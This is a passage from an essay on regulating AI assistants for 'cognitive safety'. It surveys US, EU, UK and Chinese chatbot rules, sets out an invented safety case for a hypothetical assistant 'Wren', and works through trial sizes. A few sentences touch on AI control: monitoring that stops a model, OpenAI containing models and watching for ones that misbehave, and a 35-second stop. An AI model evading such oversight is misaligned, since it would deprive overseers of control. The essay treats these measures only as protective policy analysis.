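New York instead banned specific behaviours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to a minor, such as encouraging self-harm or pretending to be human. The state has to prove that a chatbot did something on the list, and the company does not have to study anything. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, according to *New York's governor signs youth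 AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). A policy analyst told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes a Utah law under which developers test a mental-health chatbot to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. Most of these laws don't give companies a comparator. But the statute makes testing one of the conditions for a legal defence, so a company can skip it and go without that defence. The law also doesn't apply to an assistant that doesn't claim to offer therapy.

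States concentrate on children partly because a White House executive order of December 2025 discouraged them from regulating AI but made an exception for child safety. As a result, adults get much less protection.

Congress has not passed a chatbot law. The KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis information and break reminders, passed the House in June 2026. The GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions, was still at the introductory stage in August, according to JCOTS. Each bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

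As introduced, one of the bills, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require the health department to follow minors for four years, at public expense, to study the risks and benefits of chatbots for their mental health. Even this study would not examine what children can do unaided. The bill would also block states from legislating on the matters it covers, so they could not pass such laws in response to early results.

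### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act puts the burden of proof on different parties in different articles. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a weakness such as young age, in ways that cause significant harm. The ban doesn't require any test before sale, so an authority has to prove a violation. That authority may be a national regulator, or the European Commission when one company develops both the model and the assistant, as OpenAI does.

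The authority must show that the system used a manipulative technique, that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that they then made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended any of this, and it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

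An assistant that writes an essay on request deceives nobody, so the ban doesn't cover lost writing skill. Flattery comes closer to being covered. An authority could cite the experiments by Cheng and colleagues to argue that flattery impairs users' judgement, but it would still have to show that the flattery was manipulative and the harm significant.

Another part of the Act puts the burden of production on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include negative effects on public health or society as a whole. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

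The Act's definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A decline in reasoning among millions of Europeans would surely affect society as a whole, but it may fall outside the definition because a pupil could outsource homework to a much older model. The code of practice that OpenAI and several competitors signed names four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. The companies must also look for other risks, but nobody has told them to include lost skills. The Commission could test whether the definition covers lost skills by asking OpenAI what it knows about its users' unaided performance.

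The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act at the end of 2026, aimed at manipulative and addictive design in consumer products. The proposal would impose no duties until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, which usually takes years.

Britain requires less. Its Online Safety Act applies to some generative AI services, but Peart and colleagues report that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the Act's narrow definitions. If Parliament extended the Act to them, companies would have to deal with content that promotes suicide or serious self-harm. British regulators treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, so medical device rules don't cover general-purpose assistants either.

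### China

China comes closest to premarket approval for everyday assistants. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators mainly want evidence that the model will not produce forbidden content, including political content. The rules also require companies to prevent minors from relying too much on generative AI. This requirement is closer to cognitive safety than anything in Adam's Law, but the rules do not define over-reliance or require companies to measure it.

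Separate rules on human-like interactive AI took effect in July 2026. They cover services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, so they are aimed more at companions than at assistants for work or study. The December 2025 draft required a safety assessment when a company launched such a service and again when the service reached one million registered users. The second assessment would suit any assistant, since trials before launch miss rare harms. But the rules focus on emotional dependence and crises, and do not require a company to prove anything about a user's ability to reason alone.

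### Can America license a product that talks?

An American law requiring permission to sell an everyday assistant would face a First Amendment objection that drug laws do not, because an assistant mostly produces words. Courts are especially suspicious of licences that people must obtain before they speak. JCOTS notes that the amendment also protects the right to listen. Users could therefore challenge the law even if a computer program has no right to speak.

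Free-speech cases also assign the burden of proof, and the Supreme Court placed it on the government in two of them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court promptly and prove that the Constitution does not protect it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. California had relied on studies linking the games to aggression. The Court found that the studies showed small effects and at best a correlation, and it held that California bore the risk of uncertainty.

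If courts treated an AI assistant like a film or a game, precautionary rules would be very hard to defend, because under *Brown* incomplete evidence counts against the state.

The counterargument is that a product's design is not speech. A two-hour limit on use, for example, applies regardless of what the assistant says, and courts judge such rules more leniently than rules based on content. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the judge declined to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The FDA already reviews medical software whose only output is information.

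The distinction is harder to draw for rules that would protect thinking. A rule that makes Astra give hints before answers is about teaching, but it also dictates what Astra may write. Courts can reject even a duty to assess risks. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made online companies report on whether their designs exposed children to harmful material, because the law forced companies to give opinions about content. Companies could bring a similar challenge to Adam's Law, although its assessments concern harms to children more than the content children see.

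A duty to run a trial and publish the results would probably be easier to defend than a licence. It would require disclosure of facts about a product, such as how well users reason unaided after a year, without restricting the assistant's answers or sales. If the trial found a substantial cognitive loss, the state would have the causal evidence that California lacked in *Brown*.

### How far the rules reach reasoning and skill

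None of these rules expressly requires OpenAI to test whether using Astra for a year weakens an adult's reasoning, memory or skill. The EU's systemic-risk duties are the most likely to be read as requiring such a test, and China's rule on over-reliance comes closest to requiring one for children.

| Rule | Who must produce evidence | About what | Without it | Reasoning or skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
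| US: FDA device law | A company that claims to treat illness | Safety and effectiveness | No sale | Only for medical products |
| US: FTC advertising rules | A company that advertises a benefit | The advertised claim | The FTC can sue | Only if advertised |
| California: SB 243 | The operator | A protocol on suicide and self-harm | The chatbot may not talk to users | No |
| California: Adam's Law, main duties from July 2027 | An operator that admits children | Four kinds of harm to children | Penalties | Not named |
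| New York: from January 2027 | The state | Banned features | No penalty | No |
| EU: ban on manipulation | The authority | Manipulation and significant harm | The product stays on sale | Only impaired decisions |
| EU: systemic-risk duties | Providers of the most capable models | Risks to health, safety, rights or society | Fines | Arguable |
| UK: Online Safety Act | Nobody, for most general-purpose assistants | Nothing | The product stays on sale | No |
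| China: 2023 rules | The provider | Mainly forbidden content | No lawful public launch | Over-reliance by minors, undefined |
| China: human-like AI rules | The provider of a companion service | Mainly dependence and crises | Regulators can act against the service | No |

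## What would a safety case for an everyday AI assistant contain?

A law could require a company to test whether its assistant weakens users' reasoning, but a regulator could not tell from the test results alone whether the assistant was safe. Someone has to explain what the results show and what remains uncertain. Engineers in dangerous industries do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

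### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, Britain required them for offshore platforms too. The operator explains how its own platform could kill people, what it has done to prevent that, and why this is enough, instead of the regulator prescribing every valve and alarm. This approach suits products too varied or too new for a fixed list of rules, which is part of its appeal for AI.

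A safety case starts from a claim, for example that a lift will not fall. The evidence might be a test in which the cables held five times the lift's full load. The argument connecting the two is that the lift could fall only if the cables snapped or their fixings came loose, and the test showed that the cables will not snap. Writing this down makes it obvious that nobody has tested the fixings. Engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check, and often draw the result as a tree in goal structuring notation.

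AI developers sometimes leave out the argument that connects their evidence to their claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for doing this with a claim about cyberattacks. A company could make the same mistake by claiming that its assistant handles people in crisis well because it passed a test of single messages. This claim assumes that people in crisis reveal everything in one message. Stating the assumption makes it look doubtful, and Peart and colleagues' tests of long chats show how much the claim depends on it.

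No safety case can show that a product is free of risk. The British rule is to make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Someone responsible for the product then has to accept the remaining risk.

### Safety cases for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer would list the outcomes it must prevent and argue that each is unlikely. It could argue that the model is incapable of causing them, that controls such as monitoring would stop the model, or that the model reliably behaves well. For systems too complex for people to judge, the developer might eventually rely on a trustworthy AI adviser.

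*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator would choose the categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and the developer would have to show that the risks stayed below them. The paper's illustrative threshold for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons is one in 100,000. Its eight example categories include cyberattacks, economic shocks and misinformation, but not harm to ordinary users' reasoning.

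These arguments mostly concern what a model does, so they can't establish cognitive safety by themselves. A cognitive safety case also needs evidence about people.

OpenAI has recently taken up the idea of safety cases for training its models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and gives first guidelines on technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of models that misbehave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out how the company contains models during research, monitors them when staff use them, and guards against misuse and misbehaviour after release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that after release OpenAI looks for customers who misuse its models for cyberattacks or biological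 weapons or try to copy them, and for models that misbehave on their own.

None of this covers what a year of use does to a person's reasoning. The closest OpenAI comes is "harmful manipulation", a risk area in the governance framework it published in May (OpenAI, 2026). Feakins and colleagues point out that a flattering model could cause psychological harm, and that some writers on AI safety cases define harm too narrowly to include this. Those writers want to concentrate on catastrophes, but safety cases also work for smaller harms.

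### A claim that could turn out false

Suppose a company sells an assistant called Wren to 50 million people and wants to show that the current version, Wren 4, is safe for their minds. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, offer a pattern to copy. Their imaginary developer claims that an assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold, compared with never releasing it, and undertakes to correct any worsening within a month. The claim for Wren could have three parts:

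- Over twelve months of ordinary use, Wren 4 does not lower users' unaided reasoning, memory, writing, persistence or judgement by more than 0.1 standard deviations (SD) on average, compared with using a search engine and no AI assistant. This is true of pupils aged 13 to 17, university students, working adults, people over 65, and the heaviest tenth of users.
- Wren 4 causes no more than one extra severe reaction, such as a psychotic episode, per 100,000 users a year.
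- If Wren 4 exceeds either limit, its maker finds out within six months and corrects the product within another 30 days.

The figures are invented, but a real maker would have to commit to figures like these, because no result could contradict a claim that Wren "supports healthy thinking".

The 0.1 SD limit is a non-inferiority margin, which means it is fixed before a trial as the largest acceptable loss. A loss of that size would move someone with an exactly average score only from the 50th percentile to the 46th. But if all 50 million users lost that much, about 950,000 more of them would score below the current cutoff for the bottom tenth.

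What Wren is compared with matters just as much. A search engine would be a better comparison than a world without Wren, where most of its users would switch to a rival assistant. If every assistant weakened reasoning equally, comparing Wren with that world would let its maker show that withdrawing it would change nothing, and every other maker could do the same. The maker could also compare Wren with a version that gives hints before answers, to find out whether a safer design was available.

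The claim has to name groups because an average can hide a large loss in one of them. Suppose pupils are a tenth of Wren's users and lose 0.6 SD, while everyone else gains 0.02 SD. The average loss is about 0.04 SD, well within the limit, even though five million pupils have lost six times what it allows.

Severe reactions need a different kind of limit, because some users would have become ill anyway. International studies suggest that roughly 25 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, so about 12,500 of Wren's users would have one even without Wren. One extra case per 100,000 users would mean another 500 people a year. A maker may well be reluctant to publish that number, but any maker that sells such a product without a limit has still accepted some number of extra cases, and people outside the company can't object to that number unless it is published.

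### What the maker would have to show

The maker can divide the claim into eight smaller ones, each of which could fail by itself.

| Sub-claim | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker knows who uses Wren, how much and for what | Usage records checked against a survey of randomly chosen households | A large group missing from the records, such as children on a parent's account |
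| The list of possible harms has no serious gap | Teachers, psychiatrists and users search for missing harms and find only minor ones | Complaints or research reveal a serious harm that is not on the list |
| Wren behaves as the rest of the case assumes | Outside testers hold long, realistic conversations with it | It flatters users or hands over answers more often than the maker stated |
| Users' unaided abilities stay within the limit | Randomized trials that test people without Wren after a year | A result that cannot rule out a loss of more than 0.1 SD |
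| Children and vulnerable adults are within the limits too | Separate trials in schools, and reviews of conversations by clinicians | A larger loss in one of these groups, or protections that users easily avoid |
| The evidence still applies after an update | The new version behaves, and people use it, as in the trial | An update changes how much work people hand over |
| The maker notices harm and acts in time | Regular tests of users without Wren, and rehearsals with a planted fault | Outsiders find a breach first, or the correction is late |
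| The benefits justify the remaining risk | Measured benefits for the groups that bear the risk, and a signed list of known gaps | A cheap precaution that the maker has not taken |

Nobody can prove that a list of harms is complete, so the best available evidence is that people with a reason to find gaps have looked hard for them. The maker should also rank the harms, because someone reading through 200 minor risks may overlook a serious one.

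Tests of Wren's behaviour are quick and cheap. They cannot replace trials with people, but they help the maker judge whether a trial's results still apply to the product on sale. By the time a year-long trial of Wren 4 ends, the maker will probably be selling Wren 5 or 6. If it has recorded the behaviour that seems to matter for learning, such as how often Wren gives a complete answer before the user has tried anything and how often it agrees with a user who is wrong, it can check the new version against that record. If the new version stays within the range seen in the trial, the old result is still reasonable evidence. Otherwise, the maker needs new evidence before it can make the same claim.

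One weakness of this argument is that people may hand over more of their work to a more capable model, even if it responds to each request exactly as before. The maker therefore has to check how people use the new version as well as how it responds.

The comparator has to stay the same from version to version. If each version were compared only with the last and allowed to be up to 0.1 SD worse, five updates could leave users 0.5 SD worse off without the maker ever failing a test.

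Monitoring for slow harm also differs from the monitoring AI companies have built. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But when users lose judgement gradually, nearly all the delay comes before anyone gives that order. Correcting the product may not restore their judgement, so the maker should also report whatever it knows about recovery.

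The benefits used to justify a risk have to go to the people who bear it. If Wren saves office workers an hour a day, that may justify a small risk to them, but it is a poor reason to accept a loss among pupils.

### One branch, worked through to its evidence

Take the claim that a year with Wren does not lower the unaided writing of pupils aged 13 to 17 by more than 0.1 SD. The maker's argument is that pupils lose practice mainly when Wren writes for them. Pupil accounts therefore have a study mode, which asks for the pupil's own attempt before it helps. If pupils use study mode and it works, their writing should hold up. The maker offers invented evidence for three steps:

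- Pupils use Wren in study mode. In a survey at randomly chosen schools, 85% of pupils who use Wren have a pupil account. The other 15% use an adult's account, which has no study mode.
- In study mode, Wren seldom writes the essay. Outside testers pose as pupils in 2,000 long conversations, pleading and rephrasing, and get a complete essay in 4% of them.
- Pupils with study mode write about as well alone as pupils without Wren. A year-long randomized trial finds an average loss of 0.03 SD, with a 95% range from a loss of 0.08 SD to a gain of 0.02 SD.

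A hurried regulator might approve this, since the trial rules out a loss of 0.1 SD. But everyone in the trial used study mode, and the survey shows that 15% of pupils don't. Suppose another trial finds that pupils who get full answers from Wren lose 0.6 SD in a year. The average loss among all pupils who use Wren is then

0.85 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.6 ≈ 0.12 SD,

which is over the limit. All the evidence was accurate, and the claim was still false.

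The maker could respond by changing the product. If only 5% of pupils used adult accounts, the average loss would be about 0.06 SD. A cautious reviewer would assume the largest loss within the trial's range, 0.08 SD, so the share on adult accounts would have to be below about 4%. An age check like the one on the Glas e-cigarettes might keep it that low, though families would have to show identity documents to a chatbot company.

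The maker could instead narrow its claim to pupils in study mode. That would be honest, but the maker would then have no safety case for children who borrow a parent's account. A reviewer might also insist on treating those children as a separate group. The claim would then fail however few of them there were, because they lose 0.6 SD on average.

### Who should set the margin?

With a limit of 0.15 SD, Wren would have passed without any change. The maker benefits from a higher limit, so it should not set the limit alone.

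Leaving the choice to developers also affects which harms they count. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, found that industry frameworks concentrated on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models. They argue that this leaves out long-term effects on society, and they want thresholds set through deliberation among many parties, including some outside the industry.

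There is a good reason for that besides the conflict of interest. Whether pupils may lose 0.1 SD of writing skill in exchange for help with their other work is partly a question about what school is for, and engineers have no special competence to answer it. Teachers, parents and older pupils should have a say. But the maker's evidence is still necessary. The maker knows which design changes are possible, and outsiders who ignore its evidence might choose a limit that no affordable study could ever confirm, as New Zealand in effect did with party pills. A regulator deciding alone is also biased, because regulators get little blame for lost benefits.

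One workable arrangement would be a panel appointed by the regulator, where the maker gives evidence but has no vote. The panel should see the limit expressed in several ways, because the wording can decide the outcome. A loss of 0.1 SD can be described as a fall from the 50th percentile to the 46th, which sounds negligible, or as roughly half a year's progress in reading for American pupils of about 15. Carolyn Hill and colleagues estimated in 2008 that these pupils gain only around 0.2 SD a year.

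The panel could set different limits for different groups. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for more severe risks, and by the same reasoning the limit could be 0.05 SD for children and 0.2 SD for adults who have been told about the risk. Raman and colleagues also advise leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty. If the panel thinks children should lose no more than 0.1 SD, but suspects that the available writing test misses part of the loss, it could set the limit at 0.07 SD. However, a tighter limit requires a larger trial.

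Specialists disagree about how fixed such limits should be. Clymer and colleagues would turn guidelines into hard standards wherever possible, because clear standards are more objective. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case should fit a particular product and change with it, which a rigid standard prevents. For everyday assistants, I would set the same margin, comparator and groups for the whole industry and let each maker choose its own argument. If companies could choose the comparator, some would pick one that made their product look good, and parents could not compare the results.

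### How a safety case can go wrong

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the safety case left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that killed the crew. None of the people who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

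According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the review attributed much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. The people writing the safety case thought they already knew the aircraft was safe, so they ended up just filling in forms.

An AI company could easily make the same assumption and expect a study only to confirm it, since most of the billion people who use assistants seem fine. The Nimrod's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were at least a warning, whereas a gradual loss of judgement among users may produce no visible incident.

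Haddon-Cave also found that auditors tended to check process rather than substance, so a well-organised document could pass despite a bad argument. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints a few years earlier in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Auditors under Adam's Law could repeat the mistake if they confirm that a company has written a risk assessment without asking whether its tests could have detected harm.

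Even conscientious safety case writers tend to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they have been asked to reach. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), this confirmation bias is one of the engineer Nancy Leveson's main criticisms of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other objections to safety cases but consider this one credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias. The format may make the bias worse, because the tree of claims starts with the statement that the product is safe.

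Selective reporting does similar damage in medicine. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA with what had appeared in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies or researchers had published 37 of these. They had left 22 of the other 36 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

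The same could happen with Wren. Suppose its true effect is a loss of exactly 0.1 SD, so that it should not pass. A single trial would clear it by luck about one time in 40. If the maker ran ten trials and published only the best, its chance of passing would be about 22%:

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22.

Research that companies pay for also tends to favour their products. In a 2017 review for the medical research network Cochrane, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference. A sponsor can influence the result when designing a study, by choosing a weak comparator or a test on which its product is likely to do well. But refusing company money would leave many trials of AI assistants without funds, so limiting what the company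 controls is more practical.

### Preregistration, a counter-case and access to data

Meta's handling of Project Mercury showed why a company should register a trial in advance and promise to publish the result. Wren's preregistration would name the version, the comparator, the groups, the tests and the margin. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After that, when researchers had to register their plans, 2 of 25 did. Other things had changed too, including the treatments available to the control groups, but the size of the fall suggests that many of the earlier successes came from researchers' freedom to choose an outcome after the trial.

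Preregistration doesn't fix a bad plan. The maker could register a trial of study mode, run it flawlessly, and never look at children who use adult accounts. Someone outside the company has to look for such gaps.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which the regulator would read alongside the developer's safety case. The two sides would respond to each other in person, somewhat as happens at FDA advisory committee meetings. The regulator could pay the critics so that at least as much expert effort went into finding faults as into defending the product. In Wren's case, a competent critic would probably have multiplied the 15% by the 0.6 SD early in the review.

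Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the British defence ministry considered and rejected the idea, and they doubt whether AI researchers should revive it. But the ministry was considering a replacement, so its decision is little evidence for or against adding a second document, written by other people who have a reason to disagree with the safety case.

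Haddon-Cave's other advice needs some adaptation. He wanted the military to stop outsourcing its safety cases and to give the people who used the aircraft a major role in them. For Wren, this supports having the company's own engineers write the safety case, with help from teachers and users, because consultants would know the product less well. It doesn't justify letting those engineers judge the safety case too. Reviewers should be able to choose their own tests and rerun the analysis. The regulator should appoint them and collect their fee from the company, so that they don't lose their next contract for writing a harsh report. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be succinct and easy to understand. A parent should be able to read the main argument for Wren in ten pages, with the supporting data also available.

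In September, OpenAI announced its support for two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Whether such assessments would help with cognitive safety depends on what assessors must examine. An assessor who looks only for dangerous capabilities could give Wren an excellent report even if no one had tested any users.

Outside reviewers also need to see each participant's results, the trials that the maker abandoned, and enough usage records to tell whether people in the trial used Wren the same way as everyone else. Because conversations with an assistant can be very private, reviewers could work inside a secure system and take out only statistics. Companies will still have reasons, some legitimate, to withhold certain records. If they do, the regulator can treat any sub-claim that depends on those records as unproved.

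## Which studies could support such a case, and how large must they be?

Wren's most important evidence would be a trial large enough to detect an unacceptable loss. Many trials are too small for that, but people often read "no significant difference" as "safe". An experiment with ten people would hardly ever find a significant difference, even if the product were harmful. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had lost access to GPT-5 skipped an estimated 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more problems than the controls, with a 95% range from 0.07 SD less to 0.26 SD more. The difference was not statistically significant, so a company could report "no significant effect on persistence", even though the true effect could be more than twice the 0.1 SD limit in Wren's safety case.

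### How to rule out a loss

A non-inferiority trial avoids this mistake, because the product passes only if the whole 95% range lies within the margin set beforehand. A small trial has a wide range, so the product usually fails.

Suppose n people use Wren for a year and another n use a search engine and no assistant. Measured in SD, the difference between the two group averages has a typical chance error of √(2/n), called the standard error. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors beyond the observed loss. Bad luck can also make a harmless assistant look harmful, and one time in ten it adds more than 1.28 standard errors to the observed loss. For a harmless assistant to pass nine times out of ten (90% "power"), the margin has to cover both amounts:

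margin = (1.96 + 1.28) × √(2/n), so n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / margin².

A margin of 0.10 SD needs about 2,100 people per group. Halving the margin to 0.05 SD quadruples that to about 8,400.

These figures assume that Wren has no effect. If it lowers scores by 0.05 SD, which the 0.10 limit allows, Wren would pass a trial with 2,100 people per group only 37% of the time. If it raises scores by 0.05 SD, about 930 per group would be enough. A maker who expects a small loss therefore needs to run a much larger trial or improve the product.

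Some people in the Wren group will ignore Wren, and some controls will use an assistant anyway. If assignment changes use for only 70% of people, a loss of 0.10 SD among them appears as a difference of 0.07 SD between the group averages. The trial then has to rule out 0.07 SD, which takes about 4,300 people per group. This dilution helps the company in a non-inferiority trial, because a harmful assistant looks safer when the controls use one too, though it would hurt the company in a trial meant to prove a benefit. Researchers can't fix this by dropping people who didn't follow their assignment, since those who follow instructions for a year are probably unusual in other ways. They should analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to and tighten the margin.

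If a fifth of participants never take the final test, the trial has to recruit about 5,400 per group. Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias that arises if low scorers are more likely to drop out of one group than the other. Suppose the fifth who leave the Wren group would have scored 0.5 SD below those who stay, while the controls who leave would have scored the same on average as those who stay. The trial would then miss a loss of 0.10 SD, which is the whole margin.

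A good test before the trial starts reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can adjust for each person's initial ability. If scores before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs about half as many participants.

| Trial, each with 90% power and no true effect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Margin of 0.10 SD | 2,100 |
| Margin of 0.05 SD | 8,400 |
| Margin of 0.10 SD, assignment changes use for 70% | 4,300 |
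| As above, and 20% drop out | 5,400 |
| As above, with a good test beforehand | 2,700 |

Wren's safety case makes its claim separately for five groups, such as pupils and people over 65, so it needs about 27,000 participants in all. At an assumed $1,000 each, they would cost $27 million, or about 55 cents per Wren user. For the heaviest tenth of users, researchers would have to select participants by how much they used Wren before the trial, because heavy use during the trial is partly a result of having Wren.

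### Severe reactions

These trials are far too small to assess severe reactions. By the rule of three, 300,000 people would have to use Wren without a single case before its maker could put the rate below about 1 in 100,000. But about 75 of those people would have a first psychotic episode within a year even without an assistant, so the maker should not expect zero cases. It would instead have to show that Wren added no more than one case per 100,000 to that background. By the same kind of calculation, that would take about 52 million people per group, and Wren has only 50 million users.

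Signs of crisis in conversations are easier to study because they are more common. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, or 70 in 100,000, show signs of psychosis or mania each week. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that another 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. To rule out a 10% rise in the 0.07% figure, OpenAI would need about three million users on each of two versions, which is feasible for a company with a billion users. But the trial could only compare versions, because people who don't use an assistant leave no conversations to search. It would also count worrying messages rather than diagnoses.

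To study diagnosed illness, researchers could ask users for permission to link their usage records to their medical records, then check whether episodes tend to follow a sharp rise in use. They would still have to work out whether the heavy use caused the illness or was an early symptom of it.

### Four trial designs

Researchers could pay a random half of volunteers to give up AI assistants for a year. This design creates the largest contrast between the groups if people comply. But those who depend most on an assistant are the least likely to volunteer, and they may also be most at risk of cognitive harm.

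A trial can encourage people to use an assistant without taking anything away from anyone. A random half of participants might get a free subscription and weekly tips, while the rest do as they like. But many people ignore the offer, and others would have used an assistant without it. If encouragement raises the share of users by 20 percentage points, the difference between the group averages is only a fifth of the loss among the people it sways, and testing against a margin of 0.10 SD takes about 52,000 people per group. The result also applies only to people whom an offer can sway, which excludes a pupil who already has an assistant write every essay.

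A staggered rollout, in which a random half of schools get an assistant a year before the rest, also measures the effect of teachers adjusting their homework. But pupils in the same school resemble one another, so an extra pupil from the same school adds less information than a pupil from a new one. If 5% of the variation in scores lies between schools and researchers test 50 pupils in each, each group needs about 7,200 pupils in 145 schools for a margin of 0.10 SD. This probably explains why Google's trial in Sierra Leone had such a wide range despite its 1,763 pupils, since Google assigned the assistant to classrooms. The comparison ends when the second half of the schools get the assistant, so a one-year delay is too short to detect a loss that takes three years to appear.

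A company can most easily compare two versions of its own product, such as one that gives full answers and one that gives hints first. This would not show that either version was safe, because two equally harmful versions would produce the same results. Some users annoyed by the hints would also ask a rival assistant for the answer. Adding a third group that used only a search engine would show whether both versions do harm, if enough of that group stayed away from assistants.

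Search engines now show AI-written summaries, so even that third group needs care. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams with either ChatGPT's study mode, which guides them through a problem, or ordinary online resources with the AI summaries disabled. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but the difference in neuroscience was not significant. If the trial's three groups were equal in size, its margin of error was roughly 0.24 SD, so the neuroscience result is weak evidence about a limit of 0.1 SD.

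In a year-long study, researchers can't stop the control group from opening ChatGPT on their phones, but they can ask about it every month, check the answers against usage logs from those who agree to provide them, and publish the proportion who used it. They also need to record what people use AI for, as well as how long they use it. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, points out that two people can each use AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to get the central argument. The paper is theoretical and has no data, but the point is consistent with the experiments in which people who asked for answers did worse than people who asked for hints.

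### Choosing the tests

Wren could also pass because the test was too crude to detect a loss. Suppose half the variation in scores on a judgement test is noise. A true loss of 0.10 SD then appears as about 0.07 SD, and the trial needs twice as many people to rule it out. A maker who keeps the same margin and sample size is more likely to pass with a bad test than a good one. The regulator should therefore ask for proof that the test can detect a difference known to exist, such as the one between pupils half a year apart in school.

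The tests should resemble tasks people may one day have to do without AI. An adult might write a letter of complaint, find errors planted in an AI assistant's answer, and recall the main points of a report she finished last month. The person marking her letter wouldn't know which group she was in. A general intelligence test could miss losses in all three skills.

Persistence is harder to measure, because someone who skips a problem may be unable to solve it or may not care. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same regardless of their answers. A longer trial could offer a random half of each group a bonus for correct answers. If the loss disappears among people offered the bonus, they still have the skill.

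Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to answers arriving in seconds, which makes unaided work feel slow. If so, some of the loss might fade after a few days without AI. Researchers could therefore test people on the first day without an assistant and again two weeks later, then report both results.

### When the product changes during the trial

On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety document. It had added two more GPT-6 models a week earlier. Many users would probably have moved to something else by the end of a year-long trial of Astra.

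A trial can keep its participants on the original version, which gives a clear answer about a product that few people still use. It can also assign people to the product and let them receive updates. This is better for most purposes, because people who use ChatGPT for a year also get the updates, but researchers then cannot tell which version caused a bad result. If people join the trial at different times, researchers can at least compare those who used a version for a long time with those who hardly used it.

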